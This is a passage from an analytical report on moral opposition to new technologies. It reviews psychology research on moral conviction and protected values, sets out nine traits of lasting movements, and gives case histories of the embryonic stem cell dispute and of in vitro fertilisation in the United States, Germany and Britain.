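# Moral opposition to new technologies: six cases compared, and what they suggest about AI

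## What counts as moral opposition, and which traits are tested

Moral opposition to a technology is the view that developing or using it is wrong, which differs from objecting that it is dangerous or costs too much. People have raised moral objections to vaccines, nuclear power, genetically modified food, in vitro fertilisation (IVF), embryonic stem cell research and attempts to extend the human lifespan. Some objectors built organisations that were still campaigning decades later. Others lost interest as the technology became familiar, or never organised. People now raise moral objections to artificial intelligence (AI) too, and the older cases offer some guide to which of those objections will last.

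IVF and embryonic stem cell research both involve destroying embryos. IVF clinics fertilise eggs in a laboratory, often create more embryos than they transfer to a womb, and discard many of the rest. Scientists derive embryonic stem cells by taking apart embryos about five days old, most of them left over from IVF. Anyone who thinks an embryo has the moral standing of a person has the same reason to object to both. Yet in the United States stem cell research set off a long fight over law and federal funding, while IVF met much weaker resistance and became an ordinary medical service. Poliquin, in *Protected Values, Range Effects, Guilt, and Tradeoff Difficulty in Moral Decision Making*, uses the destruction of embryos for stem cell research to illustrate a value that some people will not give up for any benefit, no matter how many lives the research might save. IVF puts that value equally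 at stake, so the value cannot explain the difference in resistance by itself.

### Unease, conviction and organisation

"Opposition" can mean unease, moral conviction or an organised movement. Pollsters record unease when respondents say that a technology worries them or goes too far. Saying so takes little effort and commits nobody to anything. A moral conviction is an attitude that its holder experiences as a matter of right and wrong, not of taste or of benefits and drawbacks. An organised movement has staff, money, lawyers and a list of members. Unease can be widespread in a country without any movement forming, and a small minority with strong convictions can sustain a movement while most of the public is content.

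Psychologists measure moral conviction by asking about it directly. *The Psychology of Moral Conviction* (Skitka, Hanson and colleagues, 2021) describes questions such as how far feelings on an issue are "connected to your core moral beliefs or convictions", answered on a five-point scale. Respondents decide for themselves what counts as moral, so nuclear waste may be a moral matter for one person and an engineering problem for another.

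People's answers correlate with their political behaviour. Skitka and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 21 data sets (39,085 cases) in which people with stronger convictions about a cause or candidate were more likely to vote or campaign, on both the left and the right. A fair procedure is also less likely to satisfy them. When the US Supreme Court ruled that states could decide whether to legalise physician-assisted suicide, the strength of people's convictions on the subject was a better predictor of whether they accepted the ruling than their earlier opinion of the Court.

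People also gain and lose moral convictions. In a process called moralization, they come to see a matter of preference or prudence as a moral one, as happened with smoking over some fifty or sixty years. In studies that followed people over time, strong emotion predicted growing conviction more reliably than beliefs about harm did. Supporters of a technology can have moral convictions too (a parent of a sick child may think it wrong to forbid the research), and a person with a strong conviction may still be willing to weigh consequences.

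### Measuring an absolute objection

Absolutist opposition, which is narrower than moral conviction, is the view that something should be prohibited however great its benefits and however small its risks. The standard test for it comes from *Protected Values* (Baron and Spranca, 1997). Researchers name an act, such as causing the extinction of a fish species, and respondents say whether they do not object to it, would accept it for great enough benefits, or find it "not acceptable no matter how great the benefits". People who give the last answer have a protected value, also called a sacred value, which they refuse to trade for money or other ordinary goods. Baron and Spranca trace these values to rules about what a person may do, rather than to opinions about which outcomes are best. For example, someone with a protected value for forests will typically refuse to buy shares in a logging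 company even if the purchase would not affect any trees.

*Absolute Opposition to Genetically Modified Food* (Scott, Inbar and Rozin, 2016) tests for moral opposition with four statements about genetically engineering plants and animals. The first is that the respondent opposes the practice. The second, that it should be "prohibited no matter how great the benefits and minor the risks", tests insensitivity to consequences, and opponents who agree with it count as absolutists. The third, that allowing some of the practice is as wrong as allowing twice as much, tests insensitivity to quantity. The fourth is that the practice would be wrong even in a country where everyone approved of it. Four in five respondents gave the same answer to the last three statements, and most American opponents of genetically modified food were absolutists.

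Baron and Leshner (2000), in *How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?*, examined how literally to take such absolute answers. They interviewed 50 students about 13 acts, including felling an old-growth forest and raising children's IQ by genetic engineering. The students gave the absolute answer 57 per cent of the time. When the interviewer then asked them to think of a benefit that would justify the act, they could do so in about half of these cases but withdrew only about a tenth of their absolute answers.

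People shifted further when the probability of harm was low. In a later experiment, 49 participants decided whether to approve a genetically engineered wheat, given stated chances of harm and benefit. For particular harms, some said they would accept the wheat only if it caused no such harm at all, or not even then. In those same cases, they approved it 43 per cent of the time when the benefit was certain and the chance of harm was one in ten million, and under 8 per cent when the chance of harm was one in ten. In another experiment the amount of harm also mattered, which people with protected values usually deny. Baron and Leshner conclude that protected values are "strong opinions, weakly held". That description fits the wheat experiment better than the interviews, in which most students did not change their minds.

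Gray and Schein (2016), in *No Absolutism Here*, raise a different objection. They argue that people who are sure a practice does harm cannot seriously imagine a version of it with large benefits and tiny risks, so their agreement with the absolutist statement may express only how harmful the practice seems. In their parallel, nearly everyone would prohibit child prostitution whatever its benefits, because it harms children. Reanalysing the data of Scott and colleagues, they found that perceived risk predicted support for regulation more strongly among absolutists (a coefficient of 0.56) than among non-absolutists (0.41). Disgust, which Scott and colleagues had stressed, was not a significant predictor among absolutists once the model included perceived risk and anger. These results are good evidence that absolutists care about harm, but weaker evidence that their belief in harm comes before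 their opposition, because people who already dislike a technology tend to rate it as riskier.

The measure picks out people who differ from other opponents. In surveys of 1,599 people in France, Germany and the United States, Inbar, Scott and Rozin (2025), in *Moral Opposition to Genetically Engineered Food in the United States*, found that opponents who called the consequences irrelevant were more likely to be insensitive to quantity and more willing to take part in activism. An absolutist answer therefore suggests that reassurance about safety or an offer of money is unlikely to win the person over soon, but it does not show that they would refuse every conceivable exchange.

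### Taboo trade-offs

Sacred values also affect how people judge someone who merely considers a trade. In *The Psychology of the Unthinkable*, Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues (2000) gave each of 228 participants one of eight versions of a story about a hospital director. In half of the versions, the director could spend $1 million on a liver transplant for Johnny, a five-year-old boy, or on the hospital's other needs. Tetlock calls a choice between a sacred value and money a taboo trade-off. Participants who read these versions thought worse of the director if he deliberated for a long time, even when he saved the boy. Their outrage averaged 3.43 on a seven-point scale after a slow decision in Johnny's favour and 1.51 after a quick one. In the other half, the director had one liver and two dying boys, a tragic trade-off between two sacred values, and long deliberation made participants less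 angry.

The way a choice is described can thus change how people react to it. Tetlock (2003) reports in *Thinking the unthinkable* that people often go along with the violation of a sacred value when it is presented as a routine or tragic trade-off. For example, people may accept weighing an embryo against a patient's life but not against a company's profits. Communities also disagree about what is sacred. In a companion experiment with student activists, the sale of organs, votes and adoption rights outraged liberals, conservatives and socialists but barely troubled libertarians.

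### Dread, victims and "playing God"

Some opposition starts from fear. *Perception of risk* (1987) summarises research in which the psychologist Paul Slovic asked people to rate hazards on a series of qualities. The ratings fell along two main dimensions, dread and unfamiliarity. Dread covers harm that seems uncontrollable, catastrophic, fatal and unfairly distributed. Unfamiliarity covers hazards that seem new, invisible, delayed in their effects or poorly understood by science. In one study of some 90 activities and technologies, described in *Determining Risks with Statistics—and with Humanity* (1985), respondents rated nuclear power badly on nearly all these qualities. Cars, which kill far more people each year, raised few of the same concerns. People can dread an accident without thinking anyone has done wrong, but they have grounds to complain of injustice when others impose a hazard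 and the harm falls on those who gain nothing from it.

People also respond differently to a single sufferer than to statistics about many, which is known as the identifiable victim effect. In *Sympathy and Callousness*, Deborah Small, George Loewenstein and Paul Slovic (2007) gave participants five dollars and a chance to donate to Save the Children. Those who read about Rokia, a seven-year-old girl in Mali, gave roughly twice as much as those who read statistics about hunger in Africa. The effect has not held up especially well. A 2016 meta-analysis by Seyoung Lee and Thomas Feeley found an average correlation of only about 0.05, and Maximilian Maier and colleagues failed to reproduce the original result in 2023. Making a small donation is also very different from campaigning for years. If identifiable victims matter to movements, it is more likely because they let opponents say who has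 been wronged.

Researchers have also studied the complaint that scientists are "playing God". In *Aversion to playing God and moral condemnation of technology and science*, Waytz and Young (2019) asked one group of Americans how much each of 19 scientific procedures, including human cloning, involved playing God, and asked a separate group how morally acceptable each procedure was. Procedures rated higher on playing God tended to be rated less acceptable (a correlation of −0.50). Similarly, individuals who saw more playing God in a technology tended to find it less acceptable, with correlations of −0.45 for genetically modified organisms and −0.43 for childhood vaccines. Neither religiosity nor belief in God accounted for this pattern.

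Waytz and Young's results on novelty bear more directly on how long opposition lasts. In one experiment, they described two medical procedures to 494 participants, an established one with known risks and a new one that reduced those risks. Participants judged the new, safer procedure to involve more playing God and to be slightly less acceptable. A follow-up experiment made the same comparison between old and new ways of sentencing drug offenders and found no difference in perceptions of playing God. In another, participants who first wrote about a time when they or someone they knew had played God rated scientific practices as slightly more acceptable. The effects are small and come from online samples of Americans, but they suggest that this aversion should weaken as a technology becomes familiar. It therefore explains early alarm better than it explains a campaign in its third decade.

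### From conviction to campaign

Many people share convictions but never act on them together. In the 1970s the sociologists John McCarthy and Mayer Zald argued that grievances are common in most societies, and that the supply of money, staff and existing organisations better explains when movements appear. A church with parishes in every town, for example, can raise a petition faster than people who agree but have never met.

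Campaigners also have to frame the issue. David Snow and Robert Benford describe framing as saying what is wrong and who is to blame, proposing a remedy, and giving people a reason to act now. Campaigners then need an institution that can grant their demands, such as a court that can halt a project or a council that can refuse a permit. Partial victories help hold an organisation together. If no official can decide the matter, even angry people tend to stop taking part.

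### The nine traits

This report tests nine traits drawn from this research and from the history of the movements. The first five in the table are traits of the technology, and the last four are traits of the setting in which people encounter it.

| Trait | Present when | Not sufficient |
|---|---|---|
| Identifiable victim | Opponents can point to a particular being, with a name or a face, whom they say the technology harms | A statistical rise in illness or death |
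| Breach of a sacred boundary | The technology involves an act that a sizeable community refuses to trade for ordinary goods | A general sense that it is strange or new |
| Imposed exposure | People come into contact with it without choosing to, and cannot easily avoid it | Risks that fall only on willing users |
| Dread | People associate it with catastrophic or fatal harm beyond their control | Frequent harms that are small or familiar |
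| Benefits that its users do not feel | The gains go mainly to producers or to society at large, and the user notices little | Benefits that users notice but opponents dismiss |
| Clear culprit | Opponents can blame a named company, agency or profession | A diffuse social trend |
| Site or product to target | There is a place to picket or an item to boycott or label | An idea, or research that is still remote from use |
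| Host organisation | An existing body, such as a church, union or environmental group, supplies members and money | A statement of sympathy |
| Political opening | A veto point, court, referendum, election or allied party gives opponents a way to change policy | A petition that nobody has to answer |

Some of the traits overlap. Slovic's respondents tended to dread risks they had not chosen, but imposed exposure deserves a separate entry because a government can compel people to accept a product that few dread, as with vaccines required for school. Baron and Leshner's wheat experiment provides some support for the trait concerning benefits. Participants took a protected position in 30 per cent of cases when the wheat would raise American farmers' profits and lower the price, and in 19 per cent when it would halve child malnutrition in the poorest countries.

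A host organisation counts as a trait only if it existed before the dispute and took up the cause later, since any lasting movement has organisations in it by definition. The list excludes trigger events, meaning accidents, scandals or discoveries after which attention and recruitment rise quickly. These happen at a particular time, whereas the listed traits persist, and one accident can supply a victim, a culprit and a site at once.

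### What counts as a durable moral movement

A durable moral movement consists of organisations that campaign for ten years or more to restrict a technology on the ground that it is wrong. A movement can qualify without succeeding, even if it loses every vote. Overwhelming disapproval in polls does not qualify if nobody organises around it. A burst of protest does not qualify if its organisations dissolve or move to other causes within ten years, and neither does a long campaign that asks only for better safety equipment or a lower price.

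The last of these exclusions is hard to apply because most campaigns mix moral arguments with arguments about risk. One workable test is whether the organisation would still seek the restriction if engineers removed the hazard. An anti-nuclear group that objects to leaving waste to future generations without their consent has a moral claim, even if it spends most of its time on reactor safety, but a residents' association that would drop its objection in return for a quieter cooling system does not. It is too early to say whether campaigns less than ten years old, including most of those against AI, meet the definition.

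## Embryonic stem cells: a dispute over the embryo that shaped law

Unlike most adult cells, which do one job, embryonic stem cells can become any of the more than 200 cell types in the body. They can also keep dividing in a dish for years. Researchers hoped to grow replacement tissue from them, such as insulin-producing cells for people with diabetes or nerve cells for people with Parkinson's disease.

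A team at the University of Wisconsin led by James Thomson announced the first human embryonic stem cells in November 1998. According to the Congressional Research Service briefing *Stem Cell Research*, the team started with five-day-old embryos that fertility patients had donated. An embryo of that age is a hollow ball of one or two hundred cells. Its outer layer would form the placenta, and a clump of cells inside would form the body. The scientists removed the clump and grew it into a stem cell line, a stock of cells that laboratories can share and keep growing. An embryo cannot survive without its inner cells, so deriving a line destroys it. Research on an existing line destroys no more embryos, and most of the legal compromises since 1998 have relied on that difference.

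### The moral status of the embryo

The main argument against the research rests on the premise that it is wrong to kill an innocent human being on purpose, however much good would follow. Its proponents hold that a human embryo is already a human being because, unlike a skin cell, it is a whole organism that will direct its own growth into an adult if it has a suitable environment. On this view, taking an embryo apart for its cells is wrong even if doing so leads to a cure. Many people hold this view for religious reasons, but the argument does not depend on religion. The legal philosopher Robert George defends it by saying that people have equal worth because of the kind of being they are. If their worth came from abilities such as reasoning, he argues, newborns would have little and adults would have unequal amounts.

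Many philosophers reply that moral status grows as the embryo develops. Michael Sandel, who served with George on President George W. Bush's bioethics council, pointed out that although every oak was once an acorn, losing an acorn is not like losing an oak. Others imagine a fire in a fertility clinic, where a rescuer can carry out either a five-year-old girl or a tray of frozen embryos. Almost everyone would save the girl. Defenders of the embryo answer that choosing whom to rescue differs from choosing whom to kill. A father may save his own child before three strangers, but he may not kill the strangers for their organs. The clinic example therefore shows that few people value embryos and children equally, without showing that embryos may be destroyed.

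Supporters also replied that scientists should be allowed to learn something from embryos that clinics would otherwise discard. A 2002 survey of American clinics found nearly 400,000 embryos in storage. Patients were keeping most of them for their own use and had set aside about 11,000 for research. Opponents answered that surgeons may not take a dying patient's heart early, even though the patient will soon be dead.

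Supporters also appealed to a duty to the sick, since a ban that delays a treatment harms the people who need it. If an embryo is a person, this duty does not extend to killing it to help patients, but if it is not, the delay is hard to defend. Better evidence about treatments therefore could not settle the matter for anyone who believed that an embryo is a person. *Stem Cell Research* (Johnson and Williams, 2008) lists narrower questions, including whether the donors consented, whether the embryos were created for research and whether the government should pay for the work. Politicians found it easier to compromise on these.

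### The fight over federal money

Congress had restricted federal funding for the research before anyone had isolated the cells. In 1994 a panel advising the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, recommended funding some research on embryos. In January 1996, while NIH was still drafting rules, Congress added the Dickey-Wicker amendment, named after Representatives Jay Dickey and Roger Wicker, to the annual health budget. The amendment forbids the health department to pay for creating embryos for research or for research that destroys them. It does not apply to private or state money, and the company Geron paid for the Wisconsin work.

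In January 1999, Harriet Rabb, the health department's chief lawyer, concluded that the amendment did not bar NIH from funding research on stem cell lines that others had derived with private money. She reasoned that stem cells are not embryos because they cannot develop into an organism. NIH received about 50,000 comments on its draft rules and issued a final version in August 2000, but it had not funded any projects by the time Bush took office.

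On 9 August 2001 Bush announced that federal money could support research on existing stem cell lines but not on any that scientists derived later. In the address, he called human life "a sacred gift from our creator" (quoted in HeraldNet) and said that "even the most noble ends do not justify any means" (Bush 2001, *Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States*). The policy was formally consistent with that principle, because the government would not fund research that gave anyone a reason to destroy another embryo.

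Opponents of abortion disagreed about whether Bush's compromise was good enough. The National Right to Life Committee's *Bush Blocks Stem Cell Funding That Would Destroy Embryos* quotes the group's director commending Bush for saving "the lives that he could". Richard Land, who led the Southern Baptists' ethics commission, was "deeply disappointed", according to Baptist Press' *SBC ethicists disappointed in Bush's stem cell decision*. The American Life League's *Analysis of George W. Bush's embryonic stem cell decision* rejected the compromise on the plainly absolutist ground that there is "never an acceptable reason" for intentionally taking an innocent life. Several Republican senators who opposed abortion, including Orrin Hatch, nevertheless wanted the government to fund the research.

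The limit was tighter than Bush had suggested. NIH first listed 78 eligible lines, but only 21 were usable. Some universities built duplicate laboratories so that no federally funded equipment would be used on the newer lines. In 2007 Bush's NIH director, Elias Zerhouni, told senators that he did not see how research could keep its momentum with the lines NIH was allowed to fund.

Congress tried twice to lift the limit. Its bill would have funded research on lines from surplus fertility embryos, regardless of when scientists had derived them. The House passed it by 238 votes to 194 in 2005 and the Senate by 63 to 37 in July 2006. Bush rejected it the next day, in the first veto of his presidency, and the House failed to override him. In 2007 a similar bill passed the Senate by 63 to 34 and the House by 247 to 176, and he vetoed that too. In a Gallup poll in May 2005, 53 per cent of Americans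 also wanted to ease or remove the restrictions, while 24 per cent wanted to keep them and 19 per cent wanted no federal funding at all. Opponents of the research kept the policy in place for more than seven years because the president sided with them and its supporters in Congress lacked the two-thirds majority needed to override a veto.

### Children and patients

Frozen embryos are hard for people to identify with, so campaigners introduced children who had once been frozen embryos. In 1997 a Californian agency, Nightlight Christian Adoptions, had started a programme called Snowflakes, which matched couples who had leftover embryos with couples who wanted to carry them. Hannah Strege, the first child from the programme, was born at the end of 1998, and her parents took her to a congressional hearing in 2001. When Bush vetoed the bill in 2006, in a room full of such families, he said, "These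 boys and girls are not spare parts." The children gave opponents an identifiable victim of a sort, because although no researcher had harmed them, they represented embryos that researchers would destroy.

Well-known patients and their relatives campaigned for the research. The actor Christopher Reeve, who had been paralysed in a riding accident, did so until his death in October 2004. Michael J. Fox, an actor with Parkinson's disease, appeared in election advertisements in 2006 with his symptoms visible. Nancy Reagan spoke out for the research while her husband, the former president, was dying of Alzheimer's disease.

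Between May 2004 and May 2005, the share of Americans who called embryonic stem cell research morally acceptable rose from 54 to 60 per cent. Reagan and Reeve both died during those twelve months, and a large advertising campaign ran in California. The timing suggests that the patients won some people over, though the polls cannot separate their effect from everything else that happened in an election year.

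The Californian campaign was for Proposition 71, a ballot measure to borrow $3 billion for stem cell research and make conducting it a right under the state constitution. Robert Klein, a property developer whose son had diabetes, led the effort. The Catholic Church opposed the measure, as did some supporters of abortion rights, who feared that researchers would pressure women to provide eggs. It passed in November 2004 with 59 per cent of the vote, but lawsuits by opponents held up most of the money until 2007. Voters narrowly approved another $5.5 billion in 2020. *New Era at the $12 Billion California Stem Cell Agency* (Jensen, 2026) reports that the agency Proposition 71 created was still choosing clinical trials to fund in September 2026. The federal limit therefore moved some of the research to other funders instead of stopping it.

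### The 2009 reversal

President Barack Obama lifted Bush's limit on 9 March 2009. Under rules NIH issued that July, federal money can support research on stem cell lines from any embryo left over from fertility treatment, if the donors gave written consent and received no payment. NIH still cannot pay anyone to derive a line, because Dickey-Wicker remains in force.

Two researchers who worked on adult stem cells sued, and a court allowed the case because they would face more competition for grants under the new rules. In August 2010 a federal judge accepted their claim that research on a stem cell line cannot be separated from the destruction of the embryo it came from, and halted the funding. An appeals court suspended the order 17 days later and eventually sided with the government. In January 2013 the Supreme Court declined to hear the case, ending a lawsuit that had kept the funding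 in doubt for more than three years.

### Germany

Germany went further than the United States. Its Embryo Protection Act of 1990 makes it a crime, with up to three years in prison, to use an embryo for any purpose except its own preservation. The act applies to privately funded scientists too. It did not mention imported cells, and in 2000 Oliver Brüstle, a neuroscientist in Bonn, applied for public money to work on some. Parliament responded in 2002 with a law that bans imports but allows officials to approve them for important research if the cell lines date from before 1 January 2002. In 2008 it moved the cutoff to 1 May 2007.

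The exemption resembles Bush's compromise, but a different coalition supported the German law. Catholic and Protestant leaders objected to the research, and so did many Greens, feminists and disability campaigners, some of whom supported legal abortion. They appealed to the first article of the constitution, which declares human dignity inviolable, and to the memory of Nazi doctors who had experimented on prisoners and killed disabled people. They thought it dangerous to let the state decide that some human life could be used. A community's political history, as well as its religion, can thus lead it to treat the embryo as off limits.

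### Reprogrammed adult cells

In 2006 Shinya Yamanaka's group at Kyoto University found a way to make similar cells without an embryo. Yamanaka has said that he once looked at an embryo through a microscope and saw "such a small difference between it and my daughters". His group used a virus to insert four genes into mouse skin cells, and some of those cells began to behave like embryonic ones. In November 2007 his group and one at Wisconsin announced that they had done the same with human skin cells. Scientists call these cells induced pluripotent stem cells, "pluripotent" meaning able to become any cell type in the body.

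Within days of the announcement that human cells had been reprogrammed to behave like embryonic ones, the columnist Charles Krauthammer declared the embryonic stem cell debate over. Many scientists disagreed, because they still needed embryonic cells as a standard for checking the reprogrammed ones, and the viruses used to carry genes into the cells could cause cancer. Researchers have since found safer methods, and reprogrammed cells have become a routine tool. They did not settle the argument about the embryo's moral status, but a restriction on embryonic cells now delays less research than it would have in 2001. This made the dispute less urgent for supporters of the research, but it also weakened their argument that sick people needed it and gave opponents a practical reason to offer people who do not share their view of the embryo.

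### Public opinion

Gallup has asked about the research every year since 2002.

| Year | Morally acceptable (%) | Morally wrong (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 2002 | 52 | 39 |
| 2005 | 60 | 33 |
| 2009 | 57 | 36 |
| 2014 | 65 | 27 |
| 2018 | 66 | 29 |
| 2021 | 64 | 34 |
| 2025 | 63 | 29 |
| 2026 | 59 | 29 |

Gallup's *Stem Cell Research* shows that acceptance of embryonic stem cell research rose early and then levelled off. Acceptance fell by four points in the most recent year, but the share calling the research wrong did not grow, and more people had no opinion. Opposition has stayed between 27 and 36 per cent since 2005, through the invention of reprogrammed cells and two decades of familiarity with the research. The Center for Genetics and Society's *America* (2012) reports that 72 per cent of Democrats and 44 per cent of Republicans found the research acceptable in 2012.

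The question does not measure how much people care. In July 2001, at the height of the dispute, only 9 per cent told Gallup they were following it very closely. A month later, 36 per cent said that embryos deserve the same protection as other human lives. Far more people therefore agreed with the opponents' central premise than followed the dispute very closely.

### Federal policy in 2026

The subject attracted little national attention for more than a decade after the 2009 reversal. Congress still kept renewing Dickey-Wicker, under presidents and majorities of both parties, as The New Atlantis' *Stem Cell Research Funding* notes. *FY2026 Appropriations Section by Section* (2025), from the Southern Baptists' policy arm, the ERLC, lists it in both the House and Senate versions of the 2026 health budget. Such a condition can survive without a mass campaign because legislators copy it from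 one budget to the next.

NIH reopened the question in January 2026. It first ended its support for research using human fetal tissue. Then, on 23 January, NIH (2026) stopped considering new embryonic lines and asked the public whether other cells could replace them. Scientists may still use the 503 lines NIH has already approved. The agency gave practical reasons: applications had declined, it had approved no line since December 2023, and its spending on reprogrammed cells was growing while spending on embryonic cells had levelled off.

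Many of those who replied made the moral case instead. Grassley (2026) and 22 other members of Congress asked NIH to end all funding, writing that there is "no such thing as a 'spare' human being". Roger Wicker, now a senator, signed first, thirty years after the amendment that carries his name. The signatories also objected that American regulators had approved no treatment made from embryonic cells despite more than 25 years of research. That is a fair criticism of the early promises, although one such treatment, for Parkinson's disease, entered a late-stage trial in 2025. The National Catholic Bioethics Center (2026) responded jointly with organisations of Catholic doctors, nurses and disabled people.

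Scientific societies defended the use of the cells. FASEB (2026), a federation of 20 scientific societies, told NIH that many researchers in its member societies use them, and the International Society for Stem Cell Research (ISSCR) called them the "gold standard" for comparison. The comment period closed on 24 April, and NIH does not appear to have announced a decision by early December 2026.

### Score on the nine traits

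The opposition meets the definition of a durable moral movement. Its organisations have sought restrictions since the 1990s and would continue to even if every treatment were safe. But it is not an independent movement, because almost all of the American groups exist mainly to oppose abortion or to serve a church. They could turn to that other work while stem cells were out of the news. The Washington Examiner's *Anti-abortion Republicans call on NIH to stop human embryonic stem cell research* (2026) links the revival to arguments about the legal status of embryos that followed the Supreme Court's 2022 decision to end the federal right to abortion.

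The scores below are for the United States.

| Trait | Score | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Identifiable victim | Present | Opponents name the embryo as the victim and point to children who were once frozen embryos |
| Breach of a sacred boundary | Present | A large minority regards destroying an embryo as killing a human being |
| Imposed exposure | Absent | Nobody has to come into contact with the cells, though some taxpayers object to paying for them |
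| Dread | Absent | Few people fear a catastrophe |
| Benefits that its users do not feel | Partly present | Patients hope for cures, but very few have received any treatment |
| Clear culprit | Present | Opponents can blame NIH and the scientists it funds |
| Site or product to target | Absent | The work takes place in scattered laboratories, and there is no consumer product to boycott |
| Host organisation | Present | Churches and anti-abortion groups already had members, money and staff |
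| Political opening | Present | Annual budgets, vetoes, lawsuits and state ballots all gave opponents a chance to act |

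## In vitro fertilisation: the same embryos, little lasting opposition

The 503 stem cell lines on the NIH list came from roughly as many embryos, not counting failed attempts. *On the Ethical Realities of Reproductive Technologies*, a Southern Baptist Convention resolution of June 2024, gives an estimate of between 1 million and 1.5 million frozen IVF embryos in the United States. Most will never be transferred to a womb. Anyone who objects to destroying embryos therefore has far more to object to in fertility clinics than in laboratories. IVF caused alarm in the 1970s, but the alarm faded within a few years and no large movement followed.

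### Alarm before and after the first birth

James Watson, who helped discover the structure of DNA, warned a congressional committee in 1974 that if doctors succeeded in transferring an embryo, "all hell will break loose, politically and morally, all over the world" (Khan, *Technology that brought down civilization*).

Paul Ramsey, a professor of religion at Princeton, argued in a medical journal in 1972 that doctors should not attempt IVF because they could find out whether it was safe only by producing children with it, and a child born damaged would never have agreed to the experiment. Americans United for Life, an anti-abortion group, published his case as *On In Vitro Fertilization*. Leon Kass, a physician who later chaired President Bush's bioethics council, also thought IVF was an experiment on children without their consent. Kass was unsure at first about the moral status of the embryo,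 but he pointed out that doctors had created it on purpose.

The bioethicist LeRoy Walters ranked twelve issues by how often writers on the ethics of IVF had raised them. His ranking appeared in *HEW Support of Research Involving Human In Vitro Fertilization and Embryo Transfer* (1979), which the HEW Ethics Advisory Board prepared for the US health department. Risk to the child came first, an objection that could be answered if the babies were born healthy. The status of the embryo came second, and whether the method was unnatural came ninth.

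Louise Brown, the first child conceived by IVF, was born in England on 25 July 1978. Her family received hate mail, but most people were pleased. Kiefer, in *Gallup Brain*, describes a poll of 2,684 Americans taken less than two weeks later, in which 93 per cent had heard of the birth, 60 per cent favoured the procedure and 28 per cent opposed it. When asked about themselves, 53 per cent said they would use IVF if they could not otherwise have a child. The wording of the question may have increased support, since it mentioned that IVF gave infertile couples a child and offered "not natural" as the reason to object. The Center for Genetics and Society, which campaigns against the genetic engineering of children, argues that later writers exaggerated the alarm of 1978 and that the main reactions were wonder and hope.

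Opponents had more success in blocking federal funding. Congress imposed a moratorium on funding in 1974 under pressure from anti-abortion groups, according to The Conversation. From 1975, federal rules required an ethics board to review any proposal for IVF research. The board concluded in 1979 that such research was ethically acceptable and could receive funding, as Christianity Today's *HEW Ethics Advisory Board* (1979) reported. But its mandate ran out in 1980 and the government never appointed another board, so nobody could approve a grant. Congress dropped the review requirement in 1993, but passed the Dickey-Wicker amendment three years later.

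### The Catholic position

The Vatican (1987) set out its objections in *Donum Vitae*, an instruction signed by Cardinal Joseph Ratzinger, later Pope Benedict XVI. *Donum Vitae* condemned the destruction of spare embryos, as it condemned abortion. It also rejected IVF in the "simple case", in which a married couple uses its own eggs and sperm and no embryo dies. A child should result from an act of love between spouses, it argued, whereas IVF hands the child's origin to technicians and makes the child a product. It added that a couple has no right to a child, because a child is a gift and not something to own.

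This argument is broader than the argument against stem cell research, and it persuaded fewer people. *The reception of the Instruction Donum vitae* describes many readers who accepted the condemnation of embryo experiments and donor sperm but resisted the ban on IVF between spouses. The Vatican also softened its case by telling Catholics to welcome every child born through IVF as a gift from God. It asked governments to forbid embryo research, embryo banks and surrogacy. It judged IVF between spouses to be wrong but was vague about what the law should do about it.

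### Births and public opinion

Babies conceived through IVF have been born in the United States since 1981. In 2024 there were more than 100,000, nearly 3 per cent of all US births, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Paxton says he supports IVF in pivot from Texas GOP platform* (2026). *Community attitudes to assisted reproductive technology* reports that Australian support for IVF for infertile married couples rose from 77 per cent in 1981 to 86 per cent in 2001. In a 2013 Pew survey, 12 per cent of Americans called IVF morally wrong and 46 per cent said it was not a moral issue.

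Gallup did not ask Americans about the morality of IVF until May 2024. *Americans Back IVF; Divide on Morality of Destroying Embryos* reports that 82 per cent found IVF morally acceptable and 10 per cent found it wrong. In the same survey, 49 per cent found it acceptable to destroy frozen embryos created by IVF, and 43 per cent found it wrong. Since 82 and 43 per cent add up to 125, at least a quarter of respondents must approve of IVF but disapprove of destroying the embryos, which clinics routinely do.

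### Why discarded embryos drew less resistance

One common explanation is that the loss of embryos is incidental to a couple's attempt to have a child, whereas deriving embryonic stem cells requires destroying them. The Vatican drew a similar distinction when it spoke of the "particular gravity" of destroying embryos solely for research. Most Americans do not seem to reason this way when asked directly. In Gallup (2024), only 29 per cent called research with embryonic stem cells wrong, while 43 per cent objected to destroying frozen embryos. The wording may account for some of the gap, because the stem cell question did not mention destruction. A more likely explanation for the lack of opposition to IVF is that people who hear the term think of a baby and not of frozen embryos.

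The baby is probably the most important part of the explanation. IVF had produced a child before most people had formed a view of it, whereas stem cell researchers could offer only the hope of a cure. Defenders of IVF could also point to a particular child, while in the stem cell dispute the children at the White House had represented the opponents' case. A majority of Americans already approved of IVF when only one child had been born through it, so familiarity cannot explain the initial support, though it may have helped to widen it.

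IVF became harder to oppose as more families used it. Infertility affects people of every party and church, and Schaeffer (2024), in *IVF access overwhelmingly seen as a good thing in the US*, found only modest differences in support between most groups. Even among Americans who attend services every week, 63 per cent told Gallup that IVF was acceptable. A pastor who condemns IVF is likely to be speaking to someone whose parents used it. When the Southern Baptists debated their resolution in 2024, a deacon from Michigan told them about his godson and said, "Because of him, I thank God for IVF" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2024). They still passed the resolution, but included praise for children born through IVF and sympathy for infertile couples.

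American clinics also needed no federal money because patients paid, so Congress had no annual budget vote on IVF like the one that prolonged the stem cell dispute. State legislatures could still regulate or ban the clinics, and a 1986 Louisiana law banned the intentional destruction of viable IVF embryos. Clinics there stayed open and sent unused embryos to other states for storage. Private funding helps to explain why there was no national fight, but opponents also made little use of the political opportunities they had.

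### The British settlement

In Britain, by contrast, the government asked a committee chaired by the philosopher Mary Warnock in 1982 to examine IVF and embryo research. Its 1984 report recommended that a public authority license both, and that no one keep an embryo alive in the laboratory for more than 14 days after fertilisation. At about that point the first trace of the future spine appears and an embryo can no longer split into twins. Several members dissented, some because they opposed all research on embryos and others because they opposed creating embryos for research.

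Many members of Parliament agreed with the dissenters. In February 1985 the House of Commons voted by 238 to 66 to advance a bill from Enoch Powell that would have outlawed embryo research but still let doctors create embryos to help a named woman have a child. The bill's opponents stopped it only by using up the time for debate. Scientists and patients then campaigned for Warnock's proposals, and in 1990 the Commons backed research by 364 votes to 193. The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act of that year set up the licensing authority and made the 14-day limit law.

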